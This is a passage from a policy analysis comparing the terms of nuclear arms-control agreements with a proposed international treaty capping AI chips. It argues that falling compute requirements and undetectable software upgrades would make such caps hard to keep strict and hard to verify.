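The limits in these agreements were meant to last 5 to 15 years, a reasonable range for a treaty's lifetime. The last two columns of the table apply two of the rates from the studies of AI costs to the same periods, assuming that the number of chips needed for a fixed job keeps falling at a constant yearly rate.

| Agreement | Intended term | Fall in chips needed at 1.5x a year | Fall in chips needed at 3x a year |
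|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement | 5 years | 8-fold | 243-fold |
| SALT II | 6.5 years | 14-fold | about 1,300-fold |
| Iran's centrifuge cap | 10 years | 58-fold | about 59,000-fold |
| Iran's enrichment limits | 15 years | about 440-fold | about 14 million-fold |

The largest figures are not forecasts, because limits on memory and arithmetic would take effect long before then. Even at the slower rate, a fleet of 1,000 chips could after ten years do a job that takes 58,000 today. Some agreements have no end date. The ABM Treaty, for example, lasted 30 years before the US withdrew in 2002.

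### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The equipment in the earlier cases improved more slowly than AI algorithms, for which the central estimate is 3x a year. Computer thresholds rose about 1.7x a year. MIRVs tripled the warheads in a Minuteman silo, but a country could make that change only once. Under Iran's plan, the breakout time would have fallen from a year to four months between years 10 and 13, an improvement of about 1.4x a year.

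Better missiles and centrifuges also had to be built and tested, which gave the other side something to observe. SALT II, for example, based its counting rules on missile flight tests. But a hidden AI chip becomes more productive when its owner installs new software or a smaller model, a change that satellites cannot detect.

Better centrifuges could only help Iran enrich uranium faster, because physics fixes the work needed to produce the same 25 kilograms of enriched uranium at about 4,800 separative work units, given the same feed and waste. With AI, hardware gets faster and the computation needed for a given task shrinks as well. AI also has no equivalent of the 300-kilogram limit on Iran's uranium stock, because inspectors can't measure the answers a hidden model has already produced the way they can weigh uranium.

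Restrictions on AI research would also be harder to enforce. The Iran deal allowed computer simulation of new centrifuges, even at universities, and required approval only when a design was ready to be built as a prototype. AI research has no such step, because a new algorithm is ready to use once it runs on a computer. The MIRI draft therefore has to restrict the research itself.

American officials raised the computer thresholds, which pleased manufacturers and took nothing from anyone. A cap on AI chips would instead have to fall to stay equally strict, and each reduction would take legal equipment away from its owners or put it under inspection. The cap would need to fall by two-thirds a year, whereas SALT II's cut from 2,400 to 2,250 launchers and bombers was only 6%.

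In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggests that AI agreements should update their computing thresholds as algorithms become more efficient. He also lists failure to keep pace with technology among the reasons talks can collapse. The SALT negotiators needed seven years to replace one limit with a better one. If the number of chips needed for a job fell threefold each year, it would fall more than 2,000-fold in that time.
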